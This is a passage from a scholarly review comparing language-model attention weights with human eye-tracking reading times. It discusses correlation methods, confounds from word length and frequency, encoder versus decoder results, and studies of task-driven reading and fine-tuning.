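Bensemann and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2020 recordings. Using the last layer of XLNet, as Sood's team had, they found correlations of 0.43 and 0.33 for the two experiments. They suspect their results differ from those of Sood's team because they expressed each score as a share of its sentence's total. When they used shares of the paragraph's total instead, the correlations were no longer significant.

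They connect this with an earlier finding, for other kinds of network, that the match weakens as texts get longer. But they pooled the words of all sentences before computing the correlation, so a simpler possibility is that differences in sentence length alone produced part of the match. They removed one-word sentences, in which both shares are always 1, because these inflated the results, but sentences of two or three words cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

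Results from the GECO corpus, in which people read a whole Agatha Christie novel, suggest how much the correlation depends on whether words are pooled across sentences or compared within each one. The corpus's English sentences run from 1 to 69 words. With pooled words, BERT's first layer reached 0.82. Morger and colleagues calculated the correlation within each sentence and averaged the results, and BERT's best scores on the same novel were only about 0.5. Brandl and Hollenstein (2022), in *Every word counts*, also worked within sentences but kept each reader separate. They obtained 0.26 with the first layer of a multilingual BERT, for which the pooled figure is 0.75. Part of that last drop is noise, because one person's reading times are much less reliable than an average over many people. Most of the difference between 0.75 and 0.26 probably comes from the calculation, though someone comparing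 the papers could easily take the figures for conflicting findings about the model.

The within-sentence figures also vary from one text to another. Morger and colleagues compared BERT models with readers of English, Dutch, German and Russian. In all four languages, first-layer attention, attention flow and saliency matched total reading time better than last-layer attention did. The correlation was about 0.8 for German and about 0.5 for Russian and Dutch. This doesn't show that BERT models German readers better, because the participants read different texts. The Germans read passages from physics and biology textbooks, where words averaged 6.5 letters, while the Dutch read the Christie novel in translation, where they averaged 4.5. Results were similar for the Dutch and English versions of the novel but differed between two kinds of English text.

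### Careful readers match better than skilled ones

Averaging over readers hides differences between them. For their main analysis, Brandl and Hollenstein used recordings of native speakers of 13 languages who read short encyclopedia-style texts in their own language and, in most cases, a second set in English. With the first layer of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, the average correlation for a single reader ranged from 0.37 for English speakers to 0.66 for Greek speakers. With multilingual BERT, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, again lowest for English speakers and highest for Greek speakers.

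In native-language reading, people who skipped more words matched multilingual BERT less well (a correlation of −0.41), and people who spent more time on each word matched it somewhat better (0.19). On the English texts, native speakers had a lower average match (0.26) than any group of learners (0.30 to 0.34), and learners with larger vocabularies matched less well than those with smaller ones. Brandl and Hollenstein attribute these patterns to BERT's early layers, which spread their attention evenly across words. A slow reader who visits nearly every word spreads their time in a similar way.

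Skipping may also weaken the match for a statistical reason. If a person skips 40 percent of the words, those words all have a reading time of zero, so a rank correlation can't use any differences in attention among them. Either way, fluent readers resemble the model least, which makes it harder to treat attention as a model of skilled reading.

### Attention flow against E-Z Reader and a word list

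A correlation of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Brandl and colleagues compared transformers with two much simpler alternatives. The first was E-Z Reader, the model of eye-movement control, which simulated reading times for the same sentences. The second was word frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Word frequency doesn't take context into account, so a word gets the same score in every sentence.

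The human data came from the 12 readers of the ZuCo corpus. In one task they read 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether the opinion was positive. In another they read 407 sentences from Wikipedia, looking for a particular relation, such as a person's employer. The table gives average within-sentence correlations with total reading time. T5 is a transformer with an encoder and a decoder.

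| Predictor | Film reviews | Search for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word-frequency list | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| BERT, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.09 |

BERT's attention flow matches reading times about as well as a model that psychologists built to explain eye movements, and it does better than that model in the relation search. On film reviews, though, a simple word list does as well as BERT and clearly better than RoBERTa or T5. When Brandl and colleagues pooled all the words, the list scored 0.66 and BERT scored 0.62.

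Flow through BERT's first layer alone reached 0.63 on film reviews and 0.60 in the relation search, practically the same as flow through all twelve layers. The link with the least capacity on a route limits how much can pass, so adding layers on top need not change the ranking of the words much. Attention flow may therefore match readers better than the last-layer average mostly because it preserves what was already in the first layer, rather than because it traces attention through the whole network.

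Brandl and colleagues then found that the match was much weaker within single word classes than overall. On film reviews, attention flow correlated with reading time at only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. The overall correlation can still reach 0.6 if attention flow mainly separates words like *the* and *of* from words like *director*. E-Z Reader's correlations were more even across word classes and reached 0.3 to 0.4 for the least predictable words. The transformers' correlations were higher for more predictable words, but on film reviews they exceeded E-Z Reader's only for the most predictable ones.

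### BERT and Llama on the same sentences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from encoders. Bensemann and colleagues left out GPT-2 because their method required a model in which every token can attend to every other. Mouratidi and Poesio tested a decoder, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, alongside BERT-base. They used two of the ZuCo tasks. In one, participants read 300 sentences normally, with a comprehension question after each. In the other, the relation search, participants knew beforehand what to look for.

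They used more measures of human reading than is usual in such comparisons. They kept five, including first fixation duration, gaze duration and total reading time, and added a sixth that combines the other five into one number per word. The sixth accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the other five during normal reading and 97 percent during the search, so the usual eye-tracking measures are largely interchangeable for this purpose. The correlations below are averages over all six.

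| Model and score | Normal reading | Search for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first-layer attention | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| BERT, gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama, best layer (the second) | 0.40 | similar |
| Llama, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama, gradient saliency | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Llama does worse than BERT on every measure, although it is a far more capable model. Mouratidi and Poesio offer two explanations. BERT learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides, which may be closer to comprehension than predicting the next word. Llama is also more than 70 times larger, and the study can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

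Other evidence makes model size an unlikely explanation. DeBERTa's correlations persisted at 1.5 billion parameters. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues compared five versions of BERT and RoBERTa with decoders from the Phi, Llama and Mistral families. Their 24 participants read pairs of answers to questions put to a chatbot and chose the better one. The encoders consistently matched reading times better than the decoders did, and size had little effect. But the smallest decoder, Phi 1.5, has 1.3 billion parameters, several times as many as the largest encoder in the study, so this comparison doesn't remove the confound either. A better test would compare an encoder and a decoder of the same size, trained on the same text.

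Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that encoders do better because processing context in both directions is closer to how people read. This is hard to reconcile with eye movements, because on the first pass a reader sees at most about 15 letters to the right of the point of fixation, while an encoder uses the whole sentence from the start. If reading order affected the match, decoders should do better, at least on first-pass measures.

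The way researchers calculate the scores could account for part of the gap. Neither study describes correcting for the advantage that early words have in a decoder's ordinary attention scores. Mouratidi and Poesio's scores also include attention from the task instructions. BERT's instruction tokens can attend to the sentence, but Llama's can't because the sentence comes later, so the same procedure produces different scores in the two models. Mouratidi and Poesio's saliency scores also favour early words in decoders, because they average over all predictions and changing a late word has no effect on the predictions made before it. Until someone repeats the comparison without these biases, 0.40 is better read as a result for one way of scoring Llama than as the limit of how closely its attention matches reading times.

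### Layers in decoders, and newer models

Decoders don't share the encoders' layer pattern, and studies disagree about what their pattern is. *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared each of GPT-2's 144 heads with the gaze of 18 readers. The match was weak in the bottom four layers and rose through the middle and upper ones. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found the best match in the middle and upper layers of the decoders they tested, except in Phi. But Mouratidi and Poesio found that the match for Llama 3.1, which Lopez-Cardona's team also tested, was best in the second layer, then declined and partially recovered near the end.

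Both studies that favour upper layers have weaknesses that limit how much they show. In Lopez-Cardona's data, at most three people read any one text, so the averages are noisy. Wang and colleagues found that people looked longer at words to which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.33 for gaze duration in normal reading. Five simpler language models gave the usual negative correlation. Decades of eye-tracking research have found that people spend less time on predictable words, so an error in processing GPT-2's output seems more likely than a real exception.

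Early layers have a clearer link to reading times in studies of other internal quantities. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) extracts next-word predictions from each layer of decoders. Predictions from early layers best match gaze durations, while those from later layers best match results from a slower task in which people choose between two possible continuations of a sentence. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used the models' internal vectors to predict reading times in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. Early-layer vectors predicted first fixations and gaze duration better than surprisal did, but surprisal was better for total reading time. Both results fit the idea that a reader's first look at a word depends on fairly basic information about it. Neither study's result involves attention weights, and a layer's vectors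 can carry information that its attention weights do not reflect.

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the word-by-word comparison of attention and reading times on a newer open-weight model. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* comes closest, but it relates attention between pairs of words to backward saccades and brain activity, so it has no score comparable to Llama's 0.40. The limited evidence suggests that newer models match readers less well. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that Llama 3 and 3.1 matched less well than Llama 2, just as BERT's stronger successors mostly matched less well than BERT.

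### Word length and frequency as a common cause

The simplest explanation for all these correlations is that long and rare words score high on both sides for unrelated reasons. A partial correlation tests for this by asking how strongly attention and gaze are related once the part of each that follows a straight-line relation with word length is taken out:

$$r_{ag \cdot l} = \frac{r_{ag} - r_{al}\, r_{gl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{al}^2)(1 - r_{gl}^2)}}$$

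Here *a* stands for attention, *g* for gaze and *l* for length. Suppose that attention and gaze correlate at 0.69, attention and length at 0.75, and gaze and length at 0.80. (The first figure is close to a published one; the other two are invented.) Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 between attention and gaze, which leaves 0.09 for the numerator. The denominator is the square root of 0.4375 × 0.36, or about 0.40, so the partial correlation is 0.23. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of variation that attention accounts for, which is 48 percent of all the variation in gaze but only about 5 percent of what length leaves unexplained. If attention and length correlated at 0.86 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation would be almost zero.

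These invented values are plausible. In the German textbook passages, Morger and colleagues found that word length correlated with reading time at 0.85, higher than BERT's 0.8. Length also correlated with the models' scores at 0.82 or more. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 between BERT's scores and reading time after accounting for length, but this is only a rough estimate because the correlations were averaged over sentences. Morger and colleagues also added up the attention to the pieces of a split word, which by itself gives long words higher scores. This can't fully explain the high correlations, since Bensemann and colleagues averaged the pieces and still found high correlations.

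The weaker match in the relation search fits the same explanation. Mouratidi and Poesio, citing Rayner, note that word frequency stops affecting eye movements when people search a text for particular words. If frequency is what connects attention with gaze, the connection should weaken when readers stop responding to it. ZuCo's participants read 48 sentences both ways, which allows a direct comparison. In Brandl and colleagues' analysis, the correlation for BERT's attention flow fell from 0.69 in normal reading to 0.62 in the search, and the correlation for the word-frequency list fell by about the same amount, from 0.58 to 0.49. In Bensemann's pooled analysis, BERT's correlation fell much further, from 0.72 to 0.32, though over different sets of sentences.

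However, attention flow predicted reading times better than the frequency list in both conditions, so BERT's attention must reflect something besides frequency, probably including length. On the same 48 sentences, BERT's correlation with normal reading times was 0.69, almost as high as the 0.72 correlation between the participants' own times when reading normally and when reading for another purpose.

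### What remains after controlling for text features

Few of these studies control for text features. Wang and colleagues do not, and neither do Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, although they report that word length alone correlated with total reading time at 0.43. Morger and colleagues fitted regressions with different combinations of length, frequency and model scores, and found that adding length and frequency to the model scores improved the prediction of reading times. The model scores therefore don't fully account for the effects of length and frequency on readers. This result doesn't show whether attention improves predictions already based on length and frequency.

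Mouratidi and Poesio added one attention score at a time to a baseline regression that used only the text features. For BERT, all three scores (ordinary attention, attention flow and saliency) improved on the baseline in both tasks. The regression with attention flow did best, explaining about half of the variation in gaze. For Llama, ordinary attention and saliency also helped, and the regression with ordinary attention explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation. Attention flow helped in only one of four comparisons for Llama.

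These percentages are for the whole regression, including text features, so they don't show how much attention contributed. A second analysis ranked the predictors by how reliably each one improved the fit. For BERT, attention ranked first in both tasks, and once attention flow was included, the only other significant predictors were word length and surprisal. For Llama, ordinary attention ranked close to word length in the relation search, and the other two scores were no longer significant. BERT's attention is higher for long, rare and content words and is barely related to surprisal, whereas Llama's is more closely related to surprisal than to any other feature.

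This is the best evidence that attention and gaze have more in common than a dependence on obvious text features. It has three weaknesses, each of which means that something simpler than attention could explain the result.

A linear regression assumes that each extra letter adds the same amount of reading time, but the real effect levels off. Readers already fixate eight-letter words almost every time, so a ninth letter can hardly raise the chance of a fixation. If attention scores happen to level off in the same way, they will improve the prediction by correcting the regression's assumption about length. Morger and colleagues put all their variables on a logarithmic scale to reduce such problems, but still describe the relations among importance, length and frequency as non-linear and poorly understood.

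Mouratidi and Poesio took surprisal values from the same model as the attention scores. In reading research, surprisal depends only on the preceding words, but BERT is trained to predict a missing word from the words on both sides. The BERT regressions may therefore lack a proper control for predictability, and surprisal values from a decoder would have been a better choice for both models.

The most serious problem is that the text features did not include the number of words in the sentence. Gaze and attention both entered the regression as shares of a sentence's total, so both are smaller on average in longer sentences. As with pooled correlations, even a model that gave every word in a sentence equal attention could therefore improve on the baseline. Adding sentence length to the baseline, or comparing words only within their own sentences, would show how much of the improvement remains.

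## Whether attention trained for a task matches reading with a goal

Reading with a goal is a stricter test of the match between model attention and human gaze than ordinary reading, because a word's length and frequency stay the same when the goal changes. If a new goal makes people look at different words, and a model trained for that goal shifts its attention to the same words, text features can't fully explain the match.

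Most of these tests start from the task-optimisation hypothesis, that people distribute their attention over a text in the way that best helps them do their task. Training adjusts a network to do its task better, so a network trained on the same task should distribute attention in a similar way, even without any eye-tracking data. This follows only if one distribution is clearly better than the rest. If several work equally well, a reader and a network could both be optimal but distribute attention differently. The trade-offs also have to be similar for both, but a reader needs more time to look at a word for longer, while a transformer can give a word a higher attention weight without extra computation.

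### Accuracy against the number of words read

Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, made the cost explicit. Their model, NEAT, is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and its attention is a yes-or-no choice between reading a word and skipping it. At each word, a small module receives the word itself (a stand-in for the reader's blurred preview), the network's summary of the text so far and the probability that the network gave the word. It then either passes the word on or replaces it with a blank. After 50 tokens, a second network tries to reproduce the whole passage from the summary. Hahn and Keller trained the module to minimise the average of

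$$L + \alpha n$$

where *n* is the number of words read and *L* is the total surprisal of the words, counted once when the network predicts each word and again when it reconstructs the passage. The constant α is the price of reading a word, which they set at 5. With natural logarithms, reading one more word pays off only if it makes the correct predictions and reconstruction about 148 times as probable.

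Hahn and Keller trained NEAT on about 200 million words of the *Daily Mail* and tested it on the Dundee corpus, in which ten people read 20 newspaper texts. The people fixated 61.3 percent of the words and NEAT read 60.4 percent. NEAT predicted whether a person would fixate or skip a word with 63.7 percent accuracy, compared with 52.6 percent for random guesses. But a rule that people fixate long words and skip short ones was right 68.4 percent of the time, almost as often as a prediction from another reader's fixations (69.5 percent). People were 0.85 times as likely as usual to fixate a word if they had just fixated the one before it, and NEAT came closer to this ratio (0.81) than a rule based on word frequency did (0.91).

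Hahn and Keller also gave the network only the words that human readers had fixated and measured how well it could reconstruct the text. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each word, so lower is better. Perplexity was 4.5 with the words NEAT selected, 39 with either the words people fixated or those selected by the frequency rule, and 56 with a random selection. The comparison favours NEAT, because Hahn and Keller had trained its selection for this network and because people can often recognise a skipped word in preview. Still, if people optimise a trade-off, it is probably not the one in this formula.

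Newspaper readers rarely aim to memorise every word. If the hypothesis is right, a different goal should change which words people skip. Hahn and Keller (2018) confirmed this with an eye-tracking experiment in *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, and they replaced the part of NEAT that reconstructs the text with one that answers questions. A journal version followed in 2023. In early results that Hahn and Keller (2017) presented at a conference, ten people saw a question before each of 20 news texts and ten others saw it only afterwards. Those who saw the question first fixated 34 percent of the words, compared with 50 percent in the other group, but answered more questions correctly (89 percent against 70). They also read faster overall but slowed down more at words from the correct answer. The attention of the question-answering NEAT helped to predict first-pass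 reading times even when the regression already included word length and surprisal. With ten readers per group, these numbers are preliminary, but they are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

### The best performer was not the most human-like

Transformers entered the debate with Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, the source of the early negative result for XLNet. They asked whether networks answer more questions correctly when their attention is closer to human gaze. They recorded 23 people reading 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words, and analysed the trials in which readers had the plot, a question and five possible answers in front of them. They compared the recordings with nine versions each of XLNet, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which processes short overlapping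 stretches of text. For each plot they turned gaze and attention into shares that add up to 1 and measured how far apart the two were with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i h_i \log \frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

Here *h* is a word's share of human gaze and *m* is its share of the model's attention. *D* is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

They then correlated *D* with the number of versions, out of nine, that answered the question about that plot correctly. The correlation was −0.73 for the recurrent network and −0.72 for the convolutional one, so both were closer to human gaze on the plots where more versions succeeded. For XLNet it was −0.16 and not significant, although XLNet answered 91 percent of validation questions correctly, compared with 84 and 83 percent for the other two. The −0.16 is a correlation between XLNet's accuracy and its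 divergence from gaze, so it doesn't measure how well its attention matches gaze.

XLNet's correlation is also close to meaningless, because XLNet hardly ever failed. Sood and colleagues write that all nine versions always gave the correct answer, but if that were literally true, no correlation could be calculated. Success varied a great deal for the recurrent and convolutional networks, because the study used 16 plots that most versions of those networks got wrong and 16 that most got right. The correlations of −0.73 and −0.72 are weaker evidence as a result, since the hard and easy plots may differ in other ways. Five new readers also joined for the easy plots.

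In their direct comparison, which is more useful, the recurrent network's attention was significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet's, though the difference was small and they used only XLNet's last layer. At least by that measure, the model that did the task better did not distribute its attention more like a person.

### Eight hundred exam questions

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test. It used 800 multiple-choice questions, each with its own passage of 117 to 456 words, from English exams for Chinese high-school students. Of these, 520 were local questions about a cause, a fact or an inference, and 280 were global questions about the theme, the best title or the author's purpose. Looking for matching words helps little with these questions. A program that chose the option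 most similar to the passage in spelling got 26 percent right, and one that compared word meanings got 27 percent, while guessing would get 25 percent.

Four experiments varied the readers and what they knew beforehand:

| Experiment | Readers | Questions | When readers saw the question | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 second-language readers | 800, grouped by type | Before the passage | 457 |
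| 2 | 20 second-language readers | 96, types mixed | Before the passage | 298 |
| 3 | 20 native readers | 96, types mixed | Before the passage | 506 |
| 4 | 20 second-language readers | 96, types mixed | After a first reading | 225 |

In the first experiment, 25 people read each passage. They had up to two minutes, and the bonus for a correct answer shrank the longer they took, which encouraged skimming. They answered 78 percent of the questions correctly while reading at almost twice the normal speed of native readers. In the second experiment, which mixed the question types, people read more slowly and the question had less influence on where they looked. Readers in the first experiment had apparently worked out a strategy for each type of question, as people who optimise for a task should.

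The transformers were BERT and two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, each with 12 layers of 12 heads. A model received the passage, the question and one of the four options, and calculated a score for that option from the final vector of the summary token. Zou and colleagues took the attention from this token to each word of the passage, giving 144 values per word. They combined these values in a regression that predicted the word's total reading time, averaged over the people who had answered correctly. They tested the regression on passages they hadn't used to fit it. They also standardised the attention values and reading times within each passage, so differences in passage length couldn't produce a match in the way that differences in sentence length could in some studies of ordinary reading.

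For comparison, they also tested an attention-based recurrent network, the word-matching programs, and transformers with random parameters. The correlations below are between predicted and actual reading times in the first experiment.

| Source of the prediction | Questions answered correctly | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 26 to 27% | about 0.2 |
| Recurrent network | 48% | about 0.1 |
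| Transformers, random parameters | no better than chance expected | about 0.3 |
| Transformers, pretrained | 37% | about 0.5 |
| Transformers, fine-tuned on the task | 73% | higher for local questions, no gain for global ones |

Among the transformers, the results fit the hypothesis, since models that do the task better also predict reading times better. The recurrent network breaks this pattern. It answered more questions correctly than the pretrained transformers did, but its attention predicted reading times much less accurately than theirs, and less accurately than even untrained transformers. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the recurrent network supplies one attention score per word and a transformer supplies 144. But the improvement from 0.3 to 0.5 came from pretraining, in which the models learned to fill in missing words and which included no exam questions. Training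 on the exam task improved the predictions further only for local questions.

Zou and colleagues count pretraining as optimisation for a task too, namely word prediction. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because every trained network has been optimised for something. Only the version about the reader's own task yields a distinctive prediction.

### What random networks and text features account for

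A transformer with random parameters can predict where people look, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself contributes to human-like attention. They note that their scoring method also contributes, because it adds up the attention to the pieces of a split word, which raises the scores of long words even if the model attends to every token equally. Random heads may also be able to separate common words from rare ones. Every *the* in a passage starts from the same vector, apart from its position, so a given head treats them all in much the same way, and the regression may be able to combine heads so that such words get short predicted reading times. Attention in the random networks was related to text features in every layer, which supports this explanation.

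The random transformers' correlation of 0.3 is best seen as a baseline. Based on the squared correlations, random transformers explain 9 percent of the variation in reading time and pretrained ones explain 25 percent. An untrained network therefore explains about a third as much of the variation as a pretrained one.

To test whether the match went beyond text features, Zou and colleagues removed the part of each reading time that they could predict from word length, frequency, surprisal and position on the page. The transformers still predicted what was left, with a correlation of about 0.3. When the researchers also removed the effect of each word's relevance to the question, the correlation fell to about 0.2, which means the transformers explained about 4 percent of the remaining variation. To measure relevance, they had at least 26 people per passage each mark up to five words as important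 for the answer, and discarded any set of words from which someone else couldn't answer the question. A word's relevance is the share of the remaining sets that include it.

These controls are better than those in most studies of ordinary reading. They include position on the page, and the surprisal values come from GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words. In a first version, Zou and colleagues took frequency and surprisal from a 100-million-word corpus and a simple three-word model. A reviewer pointed out that BERT was trained on billions of words and might just contain better estimates of the same quantities. The GPT-2 surprisal values correlated with the old ones at only 0.59, but the results hardly changed.

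The last 0.2 could still have either of two explanations. It may have nothing to do with the task, because the controls assume that reading time rises in a straight line with length, and the 144 heads could capture a curve that the controls miss. Or the attention weights may have picked up important words that the relevance scores missed because each person could mark only five. A reviewer also raised this second possibility. Zou and colleagues replied that the pooled sets covered 21 words per passage for local questions and 26 for global ones, and that five words were usually enough for someone to find the answer. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

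### First reading, rereading and the layers of the model

Zou and colleagues also measured the first look at a word, by gaze duration, separately from later visits, by the number of rereadings. In the first experiment, word length, frequency and surprisal influenced gaze duration and rereading about equally, but question relevance influenced rereading much more than gaze duration. A reader who wants to know why a character left home goes back to the relevant words more often, but doesn't look at them much longer the first time.

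The models showed a similar division between layers. In the shallow layers, attention depended on word features, whether the parameters were random, pretrained or fine-tuned. In the deep layers, it depended on how relevant a word was to the question, but only after fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues conclude that both people and models attend first to basic properties of the text and then to what the task requires.

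This parallel may follow from the task itself. Any system has to identify a word and relate it to the rest of the passage before it can judge whether the word matters for a question. Relevance can therefore affect attention only later in time for a reader and in deeper layers for a transformer. A spam filter that first looked up words and then judged the message would follow the same order. The match is also indirect, because it is between features and stages. A closer test would be to predict gaze duration from the shallow layers and rereading from the deep ones, then swap them and see whether the predictions get worse.

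The native readers in the third experiment read faster than anyone else, at 506 words per minute, and answered about as many questions correctly as the second-language readers. Since time cost money in the experiment, they did the task best. Yet question relevance had less effect on their reading times, and fine-tuned transformers predicted those times only slightly better than pretrained ones. If gaze reveals how people optimise for a task, this should be clearest in the most efficient readers. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process a passage so easily that they need no extra time for the relevant parts, and that they may prioritise those parts through covert attention, which an eye tracker cannot record. They may well be right, but then reading times are a poor way to test the hypothesis in the most skilled readers.

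The same finding might explain why earlier studies disagreed. Fine-tuning adapts the last layer to the task, but the task has little effect on native readers' eye movements. Comparing the two, as Sood and colleagues did, would then show only a weak or unstable match.

### Reading the same passages without a question

Words that matter for a question tend to be long content words, and people look longer at those even when they have no question in mind. The fourth experiment tested whether this alone could produce the relevance effect. Readers had 90 seconds to read a passage before they saw the question, then up to 30 seconds to look at the passage again, though they used only two or three on average. In the first reading, pretrained and fine-tuned models predicted reading times equally well, and the relevance effect was much smaller than in the other three experiments. The second experiment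 used the same 96 passages and the same kind of readers, so the smaller effect can't be due to the words themselves.

The control changed the payment as well as the question. The bonus in the fourth experiment depended only on how long people took over the second reading, so they could take their time over the first and try to remember everything. Some of the difference in eye movements may come from this lack of time pressure.

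The other detail is that relevance predicted reading time in the fourth experiment for global questions (p = 0.003) but not for local ones (p = 0.228). These p-values come from Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), an earlier version of the paper under the same title. The difference makes sense if people reading for general understanding already look for the theme and purpose of a text. A question such as "What is the passage mainly about?" would then barely change their task. This would also help explain why fine-tuning brought no improvement for global questions in any of the four experiments. For local questions, the improvement was significant whenever readers knew the question, although only just for native readers (p = 0.041), and it disappeared when they didn't. That pattern is the study's best evidence for the hypothesis, because it is hard to see how text features could produce it.

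### Fitted coefficients and the missing optimum

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' reports alongside the paper. All three reviewers were positive, but one objected that Zou and colleagues had never derived an optimal distribution of attention. Instead, they had extracted 144 distributions and used regression to find the weighted combination that best reproduced human reading times.

The correlations come from passages that the regression hadn't seen, so overfitting is not the main problem. But the model doesn't use the regression's mixture of heads. A regression can even give a head a negative coefficient, so that more attention to a word predicts a shorter reading time. Suppose that one head attends mostly to names and another to punctuation. The regression could add the first and subtract the second to get close to human gaze, but the network used both heads unchanged to answer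 the exam questions. A good fit therefore shows that the heads contain information about where people look, but not that the distribution which solves the task resembles the human one.

In response, Zou and colleagues calculated the plain average of all 144 heads, which involves no fitting to human data except for scale. For the fine-tuned models, this average correlated with reading time at 0.3, well above the recurrent network's 0.1. They also toned down their claim from deriving "the optimal attention distribution" to deriving a set of weights "optimized for the goal-directed reading task". The average is the fairer test of the hypothesis, and 0.3 is a modest result. Some of that correlation may arise because long words are split into more tokens and so receive more attention. One could measure how much of the 0.3 is due to training by comparing it with the result for the plain average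 of the random heads.

The same reviewer proposed a stronger test. Readers in the first experiment had adapted to each type of question, so models fine-tuned on local questions should predict reading for local questions better than models fine-tuned on global ones, and vice versa. Zou and colleagues tried this, but the extra training did not improve the predictions. They think 520 local and 280 global questions were too few to change models already trained on about 88,000 similar ones.

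Yet the extra training did improve the models' performance on the task. Their average error on held-out questions, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, fell from 1.08 to 0.96 for BERT, from 1.16 to 0.76 for ALBERT and from 0.68 to 0.54 for RoBERTa. For ALBERT, the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 0.31 to 0.47. People can change their reading strategy after a few examples, but training on several hundred did not make the models' attention a better guide to how people read for a particular type of question.

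### Whether fine-tuning makes attention more human

Other teams have also compared models before and after fine-tuning. Brandl and colleagues found no effect of fine-tuning on the match with gaze, but Wu and colleagues found one in 2024. One of these results appears to contradict Zou's, though differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The difference in method may matter most. Brandl and colleagues got their best match from attention flow, which did about as well with the first layer alone. In Zou's models, fine-tuning made attention in the deep layers sensitive to the question, while the shallow layers kept responding to word features. A score that mostly reflects the first layer would miss even a large change of this kind. Zou's regression included every layer separately, so it could detect the change.

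The reading tasks differ as well. Brandl's readers saw single sentences, and a sentence of 20 words leaves little to skip. Zou's readers had to find a few relevant lines in passages of several hundred words, under time pressure, so the task could affect their eye movements far more. The ZuCo readers were also native English speakers, the group for whom Zou found that fine-tuning helped least. If Zou's results hold, a study that uses native readers, single sentences and attention flow should find little or no effect, as Brandl and colleagues did. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that these differences in method explain why the results differ. Running Zou's regression on the ZuCo sentences, or attention flow on Zou's passages, would be a simple way to test this.

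Training for the task didn't produce human-like attention in Brandl's two small networks, which found the decisive words best but resembled human gaze much less than BERT did. People read most of a sentence even when a single word such as *brilliant* or *dull* is enough to judge it, probably because they have to understand the sentence first and can't know in advance where the decisive word will be. Sood's comparison of XLNet with a recurrent network and Zou's own recurrent network provide similar evidence. A network's performance on a task is a poor guide to how human its attention is, unless the networks being compared are otherwise alike.

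### The same paragraph with two goals

If people's gaze is close to optimal for a task and a trained model's attention is too, the model should have nothing to learn from gaze. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, found otherwise. They recorded 269 people who answered multiple-choice questions about texts, and saw that readers spent more time on the parts most relevant to the answer. Then they trained a reading-comprehension model to imitate this behaviour as well as answer the questions, and it answered more questions correctly than before. Human gaze evidently carried useful information that training on the questions alone had not given the model. This fits the idea that people distribute attention well for the task, but it counts against the idea that task training by itself brings a model to the same place. (Some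 of the benefit might also come from simply marking the relevant part of the text, which a person with a highlighter could do.)

OneStop, the later dataset from Berzak and colleagues, has 180 readers who knew the question beforehand and 180 who didn't. That is nine times as many readers per condition as in Zou's second, third and fourth experiments. The dataset also marks where the answer is, so researchers don't have to rely on sets of five keywords.

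Such data allow a more direct test of the hypothesis than any of the correlations so far. For each word, a researcher can subtract the average reading time of people who didn't know the question from that of people who did. If the first group spends 240 milliseconds on a date and the second spends 310, the difference is 70 milliseconds, and the length of the word is the same for both groups. The researcher can also compare a model's attention to each word with and without the question in the input. The hypothesis predicts that the two sets of differences are correlated, and a network that only tracks word length would fail this test. The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effects of length and frequency, because they can change with the goal, as the effect of frequency does when people search for particular words. The analysis should therefore still include text features, but they could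 no longer produce most of the match by themselves.

Another advantage of giving the model a question or an instruction, rather than fine-tuning it, is that the parameters stay fixed and only the task varies. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a change in attention may be due to the new task or just to more training. The conference poster *Investigating Task Modulation in Reading Through Large Language Models* (Ling and Fyshe, 2026) uses prompts designed to simulate one person reading the same sentences under different instructions. This method suits recent decoders, which receive most of their tasks as prompts. Mouratidi and Poesio had already given Llama 3.1 the instructions for both of their reading tasks, but they compared the model with each task's reading times separately. They did not test whether its attention shifted between tasks in the same way as people's gaze.

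## Attention weights as a model of memory retrieval in reading

Comparisons with gaze use the attention a word receives from other words. But each attention weight links two tokens, and readers make many such links without moving their eyes. When they reach *complained*, they usually retrieve *attorney* from memory. Some researchers therefore use attention weights to model memory instead of gaze, and measure the attention from a word to other words. If the model spreads attention from *complained* over several nouns, the reader should have trouble retrieving the right one and spend longer on the verb.

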